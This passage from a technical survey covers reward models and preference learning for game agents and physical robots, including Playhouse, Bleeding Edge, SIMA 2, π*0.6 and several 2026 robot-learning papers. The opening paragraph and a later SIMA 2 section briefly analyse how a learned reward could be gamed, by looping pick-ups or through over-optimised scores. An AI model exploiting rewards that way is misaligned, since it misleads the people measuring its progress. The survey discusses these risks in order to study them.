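The scheme could still reward loops, because the network scores the whole episode so far, and the utility after a second pick-up need not equal the utility after the first. If the network consistently raised the utility more for a pick-up than it lowered it for a drop, the agent would gain reward by repeating the two. The design removes the incentive to loop only to the extent that the learned utilities return to their earlier values.

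### Building the Playhouse reward model

The reward model had the same structure as the agent, plus an output for the utility, and started from the imitation-trained agent's weights. The researchers found that the reward model improved when they also kept training it to imitate people and to tell whether a scene and a piece of dialogue belonged together.

The researchers also created bad examples by altering about a third of the episodes. They either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced the solver's words with someone else's. For example, a solver that stacks books well is still doing the wrong thing if the instruction was to count the pillows. These examples served the same purpose as the distractors in Sparrow's comparisons.

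When the researchers tested the finished model on a question, it gave correct answers positive rewards and wrong answers negative ones. It penalised plausible mistakes less than incoherent replies.

They also tried a more direct design, in which a network predicted at each step whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and the predicted marks became the reward. An agent trained this way did better than one that only imitated people, but significantly worse than one trained on changes in utility. One possible reason is that the network had to predict exactly when a rater would click, while the utility model only needed a mark to fall somewhere between two moments.

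### Practising with recorded instructions

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can supervise live. The researchers therefore took a recorded episode, reset the house to its original state, and replayed the setter's actions and words step by step while the new agent acted freely.

Replaying a recorded setter gives the agent realistic instructions but rules out conversation. Suppose the setter says to put the ball in the box, and the agent asks which ball. The recording continues regardless, because the setter was responding to a different solver, which may have picked up a ball without asking. The reward model could still give the agent credit for the question, since the raters' guidelines favoured such questions. But the agent never hears an answer, so it can't learn how to use one or find out that asking leads to a better result. The next instruction also arrives when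 it did in the original episode, whether or not the new agent has finished.

As a first step towards a setter that can respond, the team trained a second agent to imitate human setters, then had the solver practise with it. In live tests with people, solvers trained this way did as well as those trained with recordings. They did worse on difficult instructions but equally well on an easier set. A learned setter must produce requests that are coherent, possible and varied, and the researchers think it needs more work. Such a setter is the embodied counterpart of the simulated user that Anthropic's researchers proposed for training chatbots over several turns.

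Throughout this stage, the solver continued to train on recordings of people as well as on the learned reward. The team also added a KL penalty but found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed it. The penalty's weight was 0.001, the same value that Bai and colleagues used for their chatbots.

### Results

People then played live with the finished agent in five-minute episodes, giving it an average of 3.5 instructions in each, and judged that it succeeded 89% of the time. The paper reports this as 92% of the human level in one place and 93% in another, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent also finished tasks faster than one trained by imitation alone, especially tasks that required it to act rather than answer a question.

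For a more controlled test, the researchers collected 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters were trying to challenge the agent. The tasks included making a triangle out of books and pushing one object with another. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and people judged the recordings. The agent trained on human feedback clearly beat the imitator. It also beat an imitator with 165 million parameters, though it had only 71 million.

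In a third kind of test, which did not depend on human opinion, a program gave instructions of the form "Put object X next to Y" and checked the positions of the objects. The imitator stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, while adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The program's checks were never used as a reward for this agent, so the improvement is good evidence that the reward model had learned something about completing tasks and not just about impressing raters.

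The researchers also trained agents directly on the program's checks for six such tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged them on the 162 scenarios, presumably because they could not handle the variety of human requests. This result supports using human judgements when the goal is to work with people. It is less informative about programmed rewards in general, because six narrow tasks are a small sample of what a program could check.

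Human feedback helped at all four model sizes the team tried, from 5 million to 165 million parameters. Performance was still rising at the largest size, but the researchers enlarged the policy and the reward model together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

#### Two rounds of tower building

The team then tested whether new feedback would keep improving the agent, using only the task of building towers. People asked the imitation-trained agent to build towers from particular objects or in particular places, which produced 55,000 episodes. Raters marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. People then gave the new agent instructions in another 66,000 episodes. The team added the marks from these episodes to the earlier ones and retrained the reward model and the agent.

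Each round produced a better agent, and after the second round the agent scored higher than people on this task. The second improvement could have come from data that included the new agent's mistakes, from having more than twice as much data about towers, or from both. Separating these effects would require training a third agent on 121,000 episodes that all came from the original imitator, similar to the matched comparison Bai and colleagues made for chatbots.

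### Speech and long-term goals

Feedback improved the agent's movements much more than its speech. The researchers suggested borrowing techniques from RLHF for dialogue agents, citing Bai and colleagues and Glaese and colleagues. Pairwise comparison, for example, should transfer easily. If a setter asks for the colour of a lamp, a program can freeze the scene, generate two answers and have a rater choose between them, which avoids the difficulty of comparing two long episodes.

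Their training settings may also have contributed to the gap. They weighted reinforcement learning five times as heavily for movement as for speech, and imitation of humans five times as heavily for speech as for movement. This kept the agent's words closer to the recordings than its actions were. The paper does not report whether different weights would have narrowed the gap.

A more basic concern is that the method could produce short-sighted agents. Raters find it easiest to mark immediate progress, and training treats every mark as equally important. But an agent sometimes has to undo its work. Suppose it has built a tower and the setter now wants a large book at the bottom. Taking the tower apart may look like a series of mistakes, so raters may mark it negatively, and the agent may learn never to do it.

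Discounting can make this worse. Suppose dismantling the tower lowers the utility from 1.5 to 0.3, and completing the new one raises it to 2.5, for an overall gain of 1.0. If the loss comes at once and the gain comes 60 steps later, a discount of 0.96 per step shrinks the gain of 2.2 to about 0.19. That is less than the loss of 1.2, so the agent would be better off leaving the tower alone. A discount closer to 1 would help in this example but would make learning noisier, and it would not correct a rater who failed to see why the tower had to come down.

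The researchers propose collecting judgements of long interactions as a whole, which would give the reward model far fewer judgements per hour of play.

### The chatbot recipe in a console game

While the Playhouse study changed the form of feedback to suit an embodied agent, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) followed the procedure for training chatbots as closely as possible. The Microsoft project used *Bleeding Edge*, a 2020 online game in which two teams of four fight across floating islands.

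The researchers studied about the first ten seconds of a match. A player appears at one of four starting points on a small island and runs to one of three jumppads, each of which launches the player towards a different part of the main island. Human players use all three, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the one they had chosen. The agent saw only the screen, ten times a second, and controlled the same 12 buttons and two joysticks as a human player.

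| Stage | Chatbot | Game agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predicts the next token in a large body of text | Predicts the next controller input in 9,875 hours of human play |
| Fine-tuning | Imitates example answers | Imitates 300 successful runs to a jumppad |
| Comparisons | Two replies to a prompt | Two runs across the island |
| Reward model | Starts from the language model | Starts from the game agent |
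| Reinforcement learning | One reward for each reply | One reward for each run |

#### Imitating everyone, then imitating success

The pre-training data came from 8,788 matches and included good and bad players and all 13 characters. The policy was a network of the same type as GPT-2, with 103 million parameters and a memory of about three seconds. In 1,000 test runs, it reached one of the jumppads 56% of the time, most often the middle one, which people also used most. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached a jumppad.

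Part of the difficulty was that the tests differed from the recordings. Every test used the same character, a ninja, and the agent began with an empty memory, whereas the recordings showed what had happened before each moment, including an animation of the character appearing.

For fine-tuning, the researchers selected 100 successful runs to each jumppad, all with the ninja. The success rate rose to 89%, and the agent visited the three pads about equally often. These figures count a visit to any jumppad, so they measure how well the agent does the task, not whether it follows a preference.

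An agent trained only on the 300 runs failed in around 20% of attempts, compared with around 10% for the agent with pre-training, and favoured some pads over others. The researchers also saw that when the pre-trained agent missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned round and went back, while the other agent kept running into the wall. None of the 300 runs showed anyone recovering from a miss, so this ability must have come from the earlier, messier recordings. The evidence is anecdotal, but it shows why imperfect human play can be useful to an agent that will also make mistakes.

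#### A reward model from about 100 comparisons

The researchers next recorded 2,400 runs by the fine-tuned agent, using 1,000 for training and 1,400 for testing. A program, rather than a person, compared the runs. It ranked runs that reached the chosen jumppad first, runs that reached another jumppad second, and runs that reached none last. Within each group, it preferred the quicker run. Comparing every training run with every other gives about 500,000 pairs.

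The reward model consisted of the fine-tuned agent's network, with its weights fixed, and a small network trained on top to give each run a single score. After training on about 100 comparisons, it already ranked more than 90% of the test pairs the same way the program did. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

To find out how much the agent's knowledge contributed, the researchers replaced its network with a random, untrained one. The resulting reward models were less accurate at every dataset size and varied widely between training runs. For the right-hand jumppad, more comparisons made them worse, and accuracy fell to about 20%, far below guessing. This is probably because 84% of the successful runs to that pad began at the same point, so the reward model may have learned to prefer short runs from that point over runs that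 reached the correct pad. Knowledge of the game apparently helped the reward models that used the agent's trained network tell the two apart.

This reward model used only a hundred comparisons, far fewer than the 5.1 million marks in the Playhouse, but it only had to recognise one destination on one small island. The Playhouse model had to judge almost any request about a house full of objects. The comparisons also came from a program, so they contained no contradictions or mistakes caused by inattention. The study therefore shows how little data a simple, consistent preference needs, but it did not test how well people judge behaviour in games.

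#### Training towards the left

Finally, the agent played 9,600 more runs, about a day of play in real time. Each run received one score at the end, and training made every action in a high-scoring run more likely. Chatbots learn from one score per reply in the same way. This works for a ten-second run because it is short, but in a five-minute Playhouse episode with several instructions, one score at the end would give very little information about which actions had helped.

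The researchers changed only the last part of the network and did not need a KL penalty, probably because the rest of the policy could not change. Every reward model they tried, including those trained on about 100 comparisons, was good enough to make the agent go consistently to the left-hand jumppad. More accurate reward models generally worked better.

### Why the agent would not go right

After the same day of training, the agent reached the right-hand jumppad only about 40% of the time, although it should have been no harder to reach.

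The cause was the fine-tuned agent's earlier behaviour. It had reached the left-hand pad about equally often from all four starting points. But only 1% of its successful runs to the right-hand pad began at the two starting points on the right. If about 30% of all runs ended at that pad, the agent reached it in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts from those two points.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent sometimes does. In the earlier example of a chatbot with two equally likely replies, the first step raised the better reply's logit by 0.5. If that reply had started with a probability of 1%, the average step would have been about 0.02, or 25 times smaller. An agent that starts on the right and almost never goes right therefore gets almost no encouragement to go right.

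The figure of 40% fits this account. Half the runs begin on the left, so an agent that always reached the pad from there and never from the right would succeed 50% of the time. Training from the right-hand starting points may also have reinforced the wrong destination, because quickly reaching another jumppad scored higher than reaching none.

Fine-tuning contributed to the problem. The 300 demonstrations contained equal numbers of runs to each jumppad, but this did not guarantee that each pad appeared with every starting point. Before fine-tuning, the first-stage agent took more varied routes. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to this agent, it learned to go left and right more evenly. It also learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate, because it was less competent to begin with.

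To fix this, they added a stage they call preference fine-tuning. They scored the 1,000 training runs with the reward model, kept the best 20%, and trained the agent to imitate those runs before starting reinforcement learning. This made the preferred behaviour likely enough for the rewards to take effect. After the same amount of reinforcement learning as before, one day, the agent reached the right-hand jumppad almost every time. The extra stage also sped up training towards the left-hand jumppad for every reward model.

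Chatbot developers use a similar technique when they train a language model to imitate its own best replies, as selected by a reward model. Very few of the selected runs can have started on the right, so the agent must have generalised from runs that started elsewhere. That worked on a small island where the same jumppad is visible from several directions. In a larger world, a developer might need to add demonstrations of the missing combinations.

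The result matters for embodied agents because their demonstrations often have similar gaps. A robot may have seen people pick up cups with the left arm and open drawers with the right, but never the reverse. Fine-tuning on such data can raise the average success rate while making some behaviours too rare for later feedback to reinforce. Measuring success separately for each starting point and each goal would reveal the gap before reinforcement learning begins.

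### Where later game agents get their feedback

DeepMind's next project, SIMA, used many games instead of a single house. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained the first SIMA agent to follow short instructions by imitating human players. They used human judgements of its behaviour to evaluate the agent, but not to train it.

Reinforcement learning would have been awkward because commercial games don't report whether a player has followed an arbitrary instruction. Each running copy also needs its own graphics processor, so researchers can't easily run thousands at once. Human judgement was also slow and expensive. Abi Raad and colleagues used judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours, and usually had five rate each video. They told the judges to be strict and to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions.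 On one set of tasks in the space game *No Man's Sky*, experienced human players passed 60% of the time and the agent passed 34%.

The successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), is a version of Google's Gemini model that controls a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from human play, then from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checked the result. Contractors placed in random game situations suggested most of these tasks, so people still influenced what the agent practised. Across the environments used in training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players.

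For games in which nobody had written such checks, the team used AI feedback. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent had completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human choices between pairs of videos in a small dataset. They thus used human preferences to refine a written rubric, whereas the Playhouse work used them to train a network directly.

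The team tried this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. At first, SIMA 2 reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game. According to Google DeepMind (2025), experience from this kind of practice can also help train the next version of the agent.

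The same Gemini-based scorer was used both to train the agent and to measure its improvement on these tasks, so over-optimisation could raise the reported score without any real improvement. A separate test, in which the researchers directed the agent by hand through the game's sequence of inventions, is more convincing. After training with self-chosen tasks, the agent progressed much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a player can build a shelter, so inflated scores can't explain this result.

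SIMA 2 can also ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which the Playhouse agent had no way to practise. This ability seems to come mainly from Gemini and from recordings to which a larger Gemini model had added suitable dialogue and reasoning. The agent learned to ask questions by imitating that dialogue, rather than from people's judgements of whether a question had led to a better result.

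Gemini's skill with language was not enough for acting, however. Without training on gameplay, the small version of Gemini succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and a larger one at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. Learning to act also weakened some of the model's other abilities. After all its training, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original small model on a coding test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions, in relative terms. The SIMA Team regards these losses as modest, and they are much smaller than in some earlier projects, where training on actions had destroyed a model's ability to converse.

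*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) still describes human demonstrations and reinforcement learning as the main ways to train agents for games. It proposes having a coding agent write new games, with instructions and programs that check whether the player has followed them. These programs can inspect the internal state of the game, which commercial games usually hide. Training on many generated tasks could avoid the narrowness that hurt the Playhouse agents trained with six scripted rewards. But someone has to decide what counts as success in each program, and for a request such as "put the cup near me", any fixed distance will sometimes fail to match what the person meant.

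## Human preferences and corrections on physical robots

After a robot folds a shirt, someone has to unfold it before the robot can practise again. Because of resets like this, training on physical robots has to work with hundreds of attempts, whereas chatbot training uses many thousands of replies. To make up for having less data, recent methods learn from every stored attempt, including the failures, and get more information from each human judgement.

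### Why the chatbot recipe is too slow

In Anthropic's early RLHF runs, a policy trained on about 150,000 samples before over-optimisation became visible. A robot allowed 200 seconds per espresso would need almost a year of non-stop work to make 150,000 attempts, not counting the time people spent cleaning up. PPO learns from the policy's own recent behaviour, so attempts by earlier versions soon lose their value. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the number of samples and unstable training as problems with using PPO on large vision-language-action models.

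PPO is also hard to apply to many recent robot policies because it requires the probability of each action. A language model computes this probability for every token it generates. Many recent robot policies instead use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a short sequence of movements. The probability of the resulting sequence is hard to compute.

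The usual alternative is to work in batches. The robots make a few hundred attempts, people label them, engineers retrain the policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy goes back to the robots. As *Physical AI* notes, engineers can also test each new policy before the next round of collection.

The stored attempts include good and bad ones. Engineers can train the policy to imitate all of them, with a label in its input that rates how good the behaviour was. When the robot is working, they always set the label to "good". This method uses information from the failures, which would be lost if the policy copied only the successes.

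### Learning from outcomes and corrections

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learned this way to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, followed by demonstrations of the particular task. The team then repeated these steps:

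1. The robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. It predicts a very low value for attempts that will fail.
3. The value function's predictions show which actions brought success closer than expected. These actions get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative".
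4. The policy trains to imitate all the actions, with the label as part of its input.

The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. The advantage of an action compares predictions 50 steps apart:

advantage = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to success. If it predicts 900 more after the robot takes 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot did better than expected. If it instead predicts 980 more, the advantage is −30. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For T-shirts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to 10%.

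Operators' corrections always count as positive. This assumes that operators correct well, but Amin and colleagues say that even experts vary and that interventions can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

A short calculation shows why asking for a positive action improves the policy. Suppose the stored attempts pick up a cup by the handle 30% of the time and by the rim 70%, and that 60% of the handle grasps but only 20% of the rim grasps are positive. Among positive actions, the handle's share is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. Engineers can exaggerate this shift with the formula

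new policy ∝ old policy × (old policy given "positive" / old policy)^β

The robot uses the handle 56% of the time with β at 1 and 79% of the time with β at 2. High values of β could make its movements too aggressive, so the team relied mainly on the threshold.

The finished robots completed more than twice as many espresso and varied-laundry tasks per hour as the version trained on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. They succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and one policy made espresso for 13 hours straight. Espresso training used 414 unassisted attempts and 429 with corrections. For T-shirts, two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised hourly output by 50%, so practice can help without corrections.

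In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. According to the main text, this result came from practice without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

The team also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with PPO and with a method that imitates better actions more strongly. Both policies folded far fewer shirts per hour. The comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage because it is designed for fresh data, but fresh data is hard to collect on robots.

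Only part of this is learning from human preference. People judged each attempt on several measures of quality, but the team merged their judgements into a single success label. Nobody compared two attempts, and no network learned to predict what people like. The preference for speed came from the researchers, who subtracted one point per step, so the value function predicts time to success. Corrections show what an operator thinks the robot should have done, but the policy learns from them by imitation. People also had to reset the scenes and label the outcomes, though general reward models such as Robometer and RoboReward are meant to automate the labelling.

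### Naming the qualities to compare

A success label can't show that one robot was quick and another careful, and an overall comparison has a similar weakness. Suppose one robot moves toast to a plate with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses a spatula but drops the toast. Raters may disagree about which attempt was better overall, but they can easily say which was more hygienic.

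Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a method around this observation in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Raters watch two complete attempts side by side and pick the better one separately for each quality, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. They can also call a tie, but ties aren't used in training. A single reward model, based on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, receives the name of a quality as text, followed by the camera images. It therefore doesn't need a separate output for each quality, and it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same.

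Its loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula once per quality and adds up the results:

loss = −Σ over qualities log σ(r(preferred attempt, quality) − r(other attempt, quality))

The preferred attempt can differ from one quality to the next. If the spatula attempt correctly leads by 1 point on hygiene, that comparison contributes 0.31. If the two attempts have equal scores for plating, where the rater preferred the fingers, that comparison contributes 0.69, and the total is 1.00. Each attempt's score is itself a sum over moments:

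r(attempt, quality) = Σ over moments g(images up to that moment, quality)

Because g takes the earlier images as input, it can reward doing things in the right order, which a score based on the current image alone could not do.

The policy, a vision-language-action model, then learns to imitate every stored attempt, with that attempt's scores in its instructions:

loss = −Σ over steps log π(action | observation, quality 1: score 1, …, quality K: score K)

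Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the researchers rescale each quality's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. An attempt with 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene was slightly faster and much less hygienic than average. When the robot is in use, its operator asks for high scores on the qualities that matter. The researchers can repeat the cycle with new attempts and judgements.

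For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs of attempts and made 1,477 judgements, about five per pair. They chose their own names for the qualities they judged, 41 in all, while the researchers set the qualities in advance for the other three real tasks. Because raters made several judgements after watching each pair, they spent much less time per judgement.

#### Results on real robots

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in the chosen bowl | Average |
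|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, similar number of judgements | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The method's average success rate is 38 percentage points above the next best, or 33 points without the bowl task. That task favors the new method because its instruction doesn't name a bowl, and only the new method lets the operator ask for one through the scores. Each method had only 20 attempts per task, so the individual percentages are rough, but the new method had the highest success rate on every task.

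#### Results in simulation

The simulated tests included a version of Physical Intelligence's advantage conditioning. In one task, the robot had to put bread and a can in the correct boxes, in the correct order, without dropping either item. In the other, it had to quickly place a nut on the right-hand peg after seeing fast demonstrations only for the left-hand peg. The researchers then asked for the left-hand peg instead.

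| Method | Bread and can, success rate | Right peg, output | Left peg, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Imitation weighted by the freeform reward | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Advantage conditioning | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
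| Overall preference, same number of judgements | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

Output combines success with speed. On the bread and can tasks, naming the qualities added little to overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. How the policy used the scores mattered far more on these tasks. Weighted imitation had the same kind of reward model as the new method but succeeded only 18% of the time.

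The peg results are better evidence for treating qualities separately. The policy learned speed from the left peg and applied it to placement on the right peg, where it was faster than any right-peg demonstration. Torne and colleagues also say that only their policy could switch pegs on request. Their detailed figures don't quite support this, because the policies trained on overall preferences reached the left peg at least 96% of the time, though they took at least 55% longer.

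The method still needs human judgements, which cost more to collect than automatic signals. Someone has to choose target scores that are ambitious but not so far from the stored attempts that the policy can't use them. The policy is also limited to a fixed list of qualities, even though the reward model accepts new ones as text.

#### Sparrow's rules and the robot's qualities

Sparrow's rule model also took its criterion as text input. Torne and colleagues don't mention this similarity or cite Sparrow, so the similarity doesn't show that one project developed from the other. The closest dialogue work they discuss used a separate reward model for each type of error.

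The two designs also use the judgements differently. DeepMind trained Sparrow's rule model on single conversations and averaged its scores, while the robot's reward model learns from comparisons and its policy receives each score separately. In the simulated tests, the researchers gave each quality its own output, so those tests don't show whether the text input helps.

#### A language model as the rater

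*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also collected a separate preference for each quality, but from the language model GPT-5-mini, which compared records of simulated four-legged robots for stability, smoothness and accuracy of speed. PPO was practical because the robots were simulated. As in the Playhouse, the reward was the change in the combined score from one moment to the next.

The robots walked as well as or better than robots trained on an expert's hand-written reward. The researchers say their method removes the need to design a reward for each terrain, but they still chose the weights by hand and made smoothness count two and a half times as much on stairs and obstacles as on flat ground.

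### Training on pairs without a reward model

DPO looks attractive for robots because it can learn from stored preference pairs. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whole trajectories, for which the implicit reward is the sum of β log(π/π₀) over all the actions. The preferences came from ranking the trajectories rather than from human raters. A language model wrote cost functions for each stage of a task, according to an aim such as safety or speed. The ranking combined these costs with whether the robot succeeded and the trajectory's probability under the policy. The probability term favours what the policy already tends to do.

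Over 30 real tasks, the robot succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, compared with 39.3% when the researchers applied DPO to individual steps and 32.3% with imitation alone. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) also used a network as the judge. The network ranked how well a robot's description of its next step matched its movements, and the resulting policy did about as well as one trained on human descriptions.

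#### Pairing a mistake with its correction

In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took preferences from a human operator and got better results on a real two-armed robot. When the robot is about to fail, the operator stops it, and the robot then moves back to a point before the mistake. A virtual-reality headset shows the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then demonstrates the right movement by remote control.

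The mistake and the correction start from the same situation, like two replies to the same prompt. The method assumes the correction is better, so the operator doesn't state a preference.

The mistaken and corrected paths soon diverge, so the later moments of the mistake have no correct action to compare against. The researchers construct one by drawing a smooth curve from the robot's position back to the corrected path. This gives the policy a comparison for each short movement instead of a single one for a long trajectory.

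Ordinary DPO failed badly on these pairs. Its loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so rewards of −100 and −102 fit a preference as well as 1 and −1. In the first case, however, the policy has become much less likely to perform the correct action, and this is what happened in training. Wu and colleagues therefore added a cost for each action's implicit reward r:

cost = −½ [log σ(r) + log σ(−r)]

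The cost is 0.69 when r is 0, 2.02 when r is 4 or −4, and 50 when r is 100 or −100. It keeps the policy near its starting point, as a KL penalty would. The researchers also kept training the policy to imitate the correct actions, then tested each part on a packing task after one round:

| Training | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
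| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and the added cost | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

Learning from mistakes as well as corrections helped most in new positions, where the full method beat imitation by 16 points. After three rounds, the full method succeeded 92% to 99% of the time on four tasks, including plugging in a USB connector. It beat the researchers' own version of π∗0.6's method by 2 to 7 points and GRAPE's trajectory loss by 3 to 7. All the methods learned from data collected the same way, but the tests used only one robot platform, and a person still had to decide when to stop the robot and how far to rewind.

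#### Preferring what the robot has never done

A correction can show a robot something it would never do by itself, which is usually impossible when people only choose among the robot's own attempts. This limitation is why the *Bleeding Edge* agent had such trouble reaching the right-hand jumppad. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to overcome it by selecting repeatedly and exaggerating each choice.

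In each round, the robot makes 30 to 50 attempts, and the method keeps the preferred 40% of the successful ones. The policy learns to imitate the successful attempts, or only the preferred ones when its input contains a special label. The researchers then apply the formula from π∗0.6 with β set to 5. In the cup example, this would raise the share of handle grasps from 30% to 99%. The new policy produces attempts that were previously very rare, and the next round selects from those.

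After 150 labelled attempts over three rounds, a real robot arm lifted an object 19.8 cm, up from 10.7 cm. With the same number of labels, another policy cut the time to place a cube from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success rates mostly stayed above 90%.

Rho and colleagues describe a user choosing the preferred attempts, but in simulated tests of their vision-language-action model, a program ranked the attempts by measurements such as height. The tests on physical robots also had measurable aims, namely speed, height and throwing distance. The results therefore provide little evidence about preferences that are inconsistent or hard to measure.

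Stronger steering in simulation reduced success by 20% to 30%, and in one task with very uniform starting behaviour, success fell to about 30%. To test whether variety helps, the researchers trained two starting policies on demonstrations in which a bowl was carried at an average height of 15 cm. Heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for the first policy and from 14 to 16 cm for the second. The first policy learned to lift the bowl to about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the second reached only 20 cm and succeeded about half the time. A robot trained on very similar demonstrations may therefore be harder to adapt to its users.

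### Rating a peeled potato

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, used ratings instead of comparisons. Their robot arm held a kitchen knife and had cameras and a force sensor. One expert rated all the peeling on a fixed rubric, choosing one of six thickness categories for every half-second and giving each stroke an overall score for smoothness, continuity and defects. They trained a reward model to predict a weighted sum of these ratings by minimising the squared error, without a Bradley–Terry model.

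Using one rater avoids the problem of people using a scale differently, but the robot then learns one person's idea of a good peel.

The researchers kept the original policy fixed and trained a small network to add a correction to each of its movements. They trained it by imitation and gave each recorded movement the weight

w = e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr))

where r is the reward. With β at 2, a movement with a reward of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with a reward of 0. A penalty on large corrections kept the robot close to its original behaviour, which matters when the blade can slip.

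With 50 to 200 recorded strokes, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials on each of cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Without further training, the apple policy peeled pears in 9 of 10 trials, and the cucumber policy peeled courgettes in 5. Training on the ratings improved performance by up to 40%, but each comparison used only five trials. Lin and colleagues also judged the results by the same kind of rubric, so the improvement shows that the robot met the expert's standard, but not that other cooks would agree with that standard.

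### One person's way of doing things

Most of these methods train towards one standard of quality, but people who share a home may want the same task done differently. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark of 312 tasks for this problem. The researchers wrote the 37 preferences themselves, and automatic checks score whether the robot satisfies them. Eight preferences concern movement, such as keeping away from part of a table. Fourteen concern how the robot performs a skill, such as placing a mug with its handle facing outward. The other 15 come from a description of the user. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

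Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in real life, giving an average score of 8.35 out of 10. This is some evidence that the examples are sensible, but the raters did not supply the preferences or judge the trained robots.

Current vision-language-action models did poorly when given a preference only in the instructions. Training on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour helped. Mixing in demonstrations without a preference helped the robots keep their ordinary skills, but could make them worse at following preferences about movement. The robots also had difficulty applying preferences to new tasks and rooms, combining two preferences, and acting when preferences conflicted.

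The benchmark tests whether a robot can follow a preference stated in words. Li and colleagues leave out preferences that a robot would have to infer from past interactions, and any that a program can't score. A user who dislikes how a robot sets the table but can't say why would still have to demonstrate the task, correct the robot or choose between its attempts.

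## General reward models for robots

A reward model trained on one expert's ratings of peeled potatoes cannot usefully score a robot folding shorts, so each new task needs new judgements. Dialogue reward models have less of this problem because one network can score a reply to almost any prompt. A general reward model for robots would take a video of any robot and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and output a number for how much of the task the robot has done.

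### How Robometer works

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a general reward model trained on about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids, along with videos of people working in kitchens. Most of the recordings show successful demonstrations, but about 140,000 come from collections that mix successes with failures.

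Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It takes the instruction and eight frames of video, with a special marker after each frame. At each marker, small added layers estimate progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. These estimates depend only on the frames up to that marker, so a robot can use them while still working.

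During training, a second video follows the first, and a marker at the end gives the probability that the first video shows the better attempt. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

total loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

In a demonstration, the progress target for frame t out of T is t/T, so the third of eight frames has a target of 0.375. This treats progress as steady, so a robot that spends half its time lining up its gripper with a cup gets half the credit before touching it. The formula doesn't work for failed attempts, in which progress may rise and then fall.

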